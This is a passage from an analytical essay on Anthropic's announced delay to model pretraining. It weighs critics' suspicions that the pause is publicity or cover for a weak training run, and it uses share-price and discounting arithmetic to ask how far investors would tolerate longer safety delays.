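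Amodei answers part of this criticism in the November essay, where he now asks Congress to make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. He does not answer the complaint that an AI company is helping to write its own rules. Anthropic can also still end the delay whenever it chooses, which makes the delay less reassuring to Karpf but probably easier for shareholders to accept.

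### Was the delay cheap publicity?

Anthropic had a reason to want good publicity. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some critics therefore suspected its motives for the delay. The LessWrong commenter wondered whether the delay was part of the normal training cycle, and another, Heather A. Cam, noted that it would end at about the time a new Congress took office. One person quoted by 凤凰网 thought Anthropic was using public alarm to obtain something like a federal banking charter, which would protect it from competitors.

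OpenAI had faced similar suspicions in August. 刘 reported that some people online asked whether AI companies would start using safety pauses to explain disappointing training runs, since outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

RogerDearnaley replied that Anthropic was also taking other expensive steps, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. That is a good reply because those researchers know whether their work has changed and could contradict a false claim. The commenter Afterimage added that a fake pause would sacrifice trust for very little gain, unless Anthropic was within a few months of superintelligence.

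The rise in the share price makes the delay weaker evidence of good intentions. A sacrifice shows that a company is sincere only if an insincere company would not make it. If executives came to believe that announcing a delay raises the share price by 16%, companies that care nothing about safety would announce delays too. Outside evaluators could confirm that a company had actually stopped pretraining, which investors can't learn from the share price.

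### What would test investors' tolerance

A much longer delay would be one test. Anthropic's share price has been so volatile that a one-day fall would need to reach about 15% to stand out. Under the standard discounting formula with a 12% rate, a delay of about 16 months would produce a fall that large. If the standard deviation of daily price changes settled at 3%, a six-month delay would be enough.

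Safety researchers want even longer slowdowns. Postponing all of a company's cash flows by three years would cost shareholders 30% of their shares' value at the same discount rate, even if every rival also waited and no customers left. Investors' calm about a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a three-year one.

A shorter delay could also be a hard test if it held back a finished product while a rival sold a better one. Investors could then see in quarterly results whether customers were leaving. Anthropic's pause on general releases could become such a test without any new announcement if its misuse classifiers still aren't ready when Google or OpenAI releases a model that customers clearly prefer.
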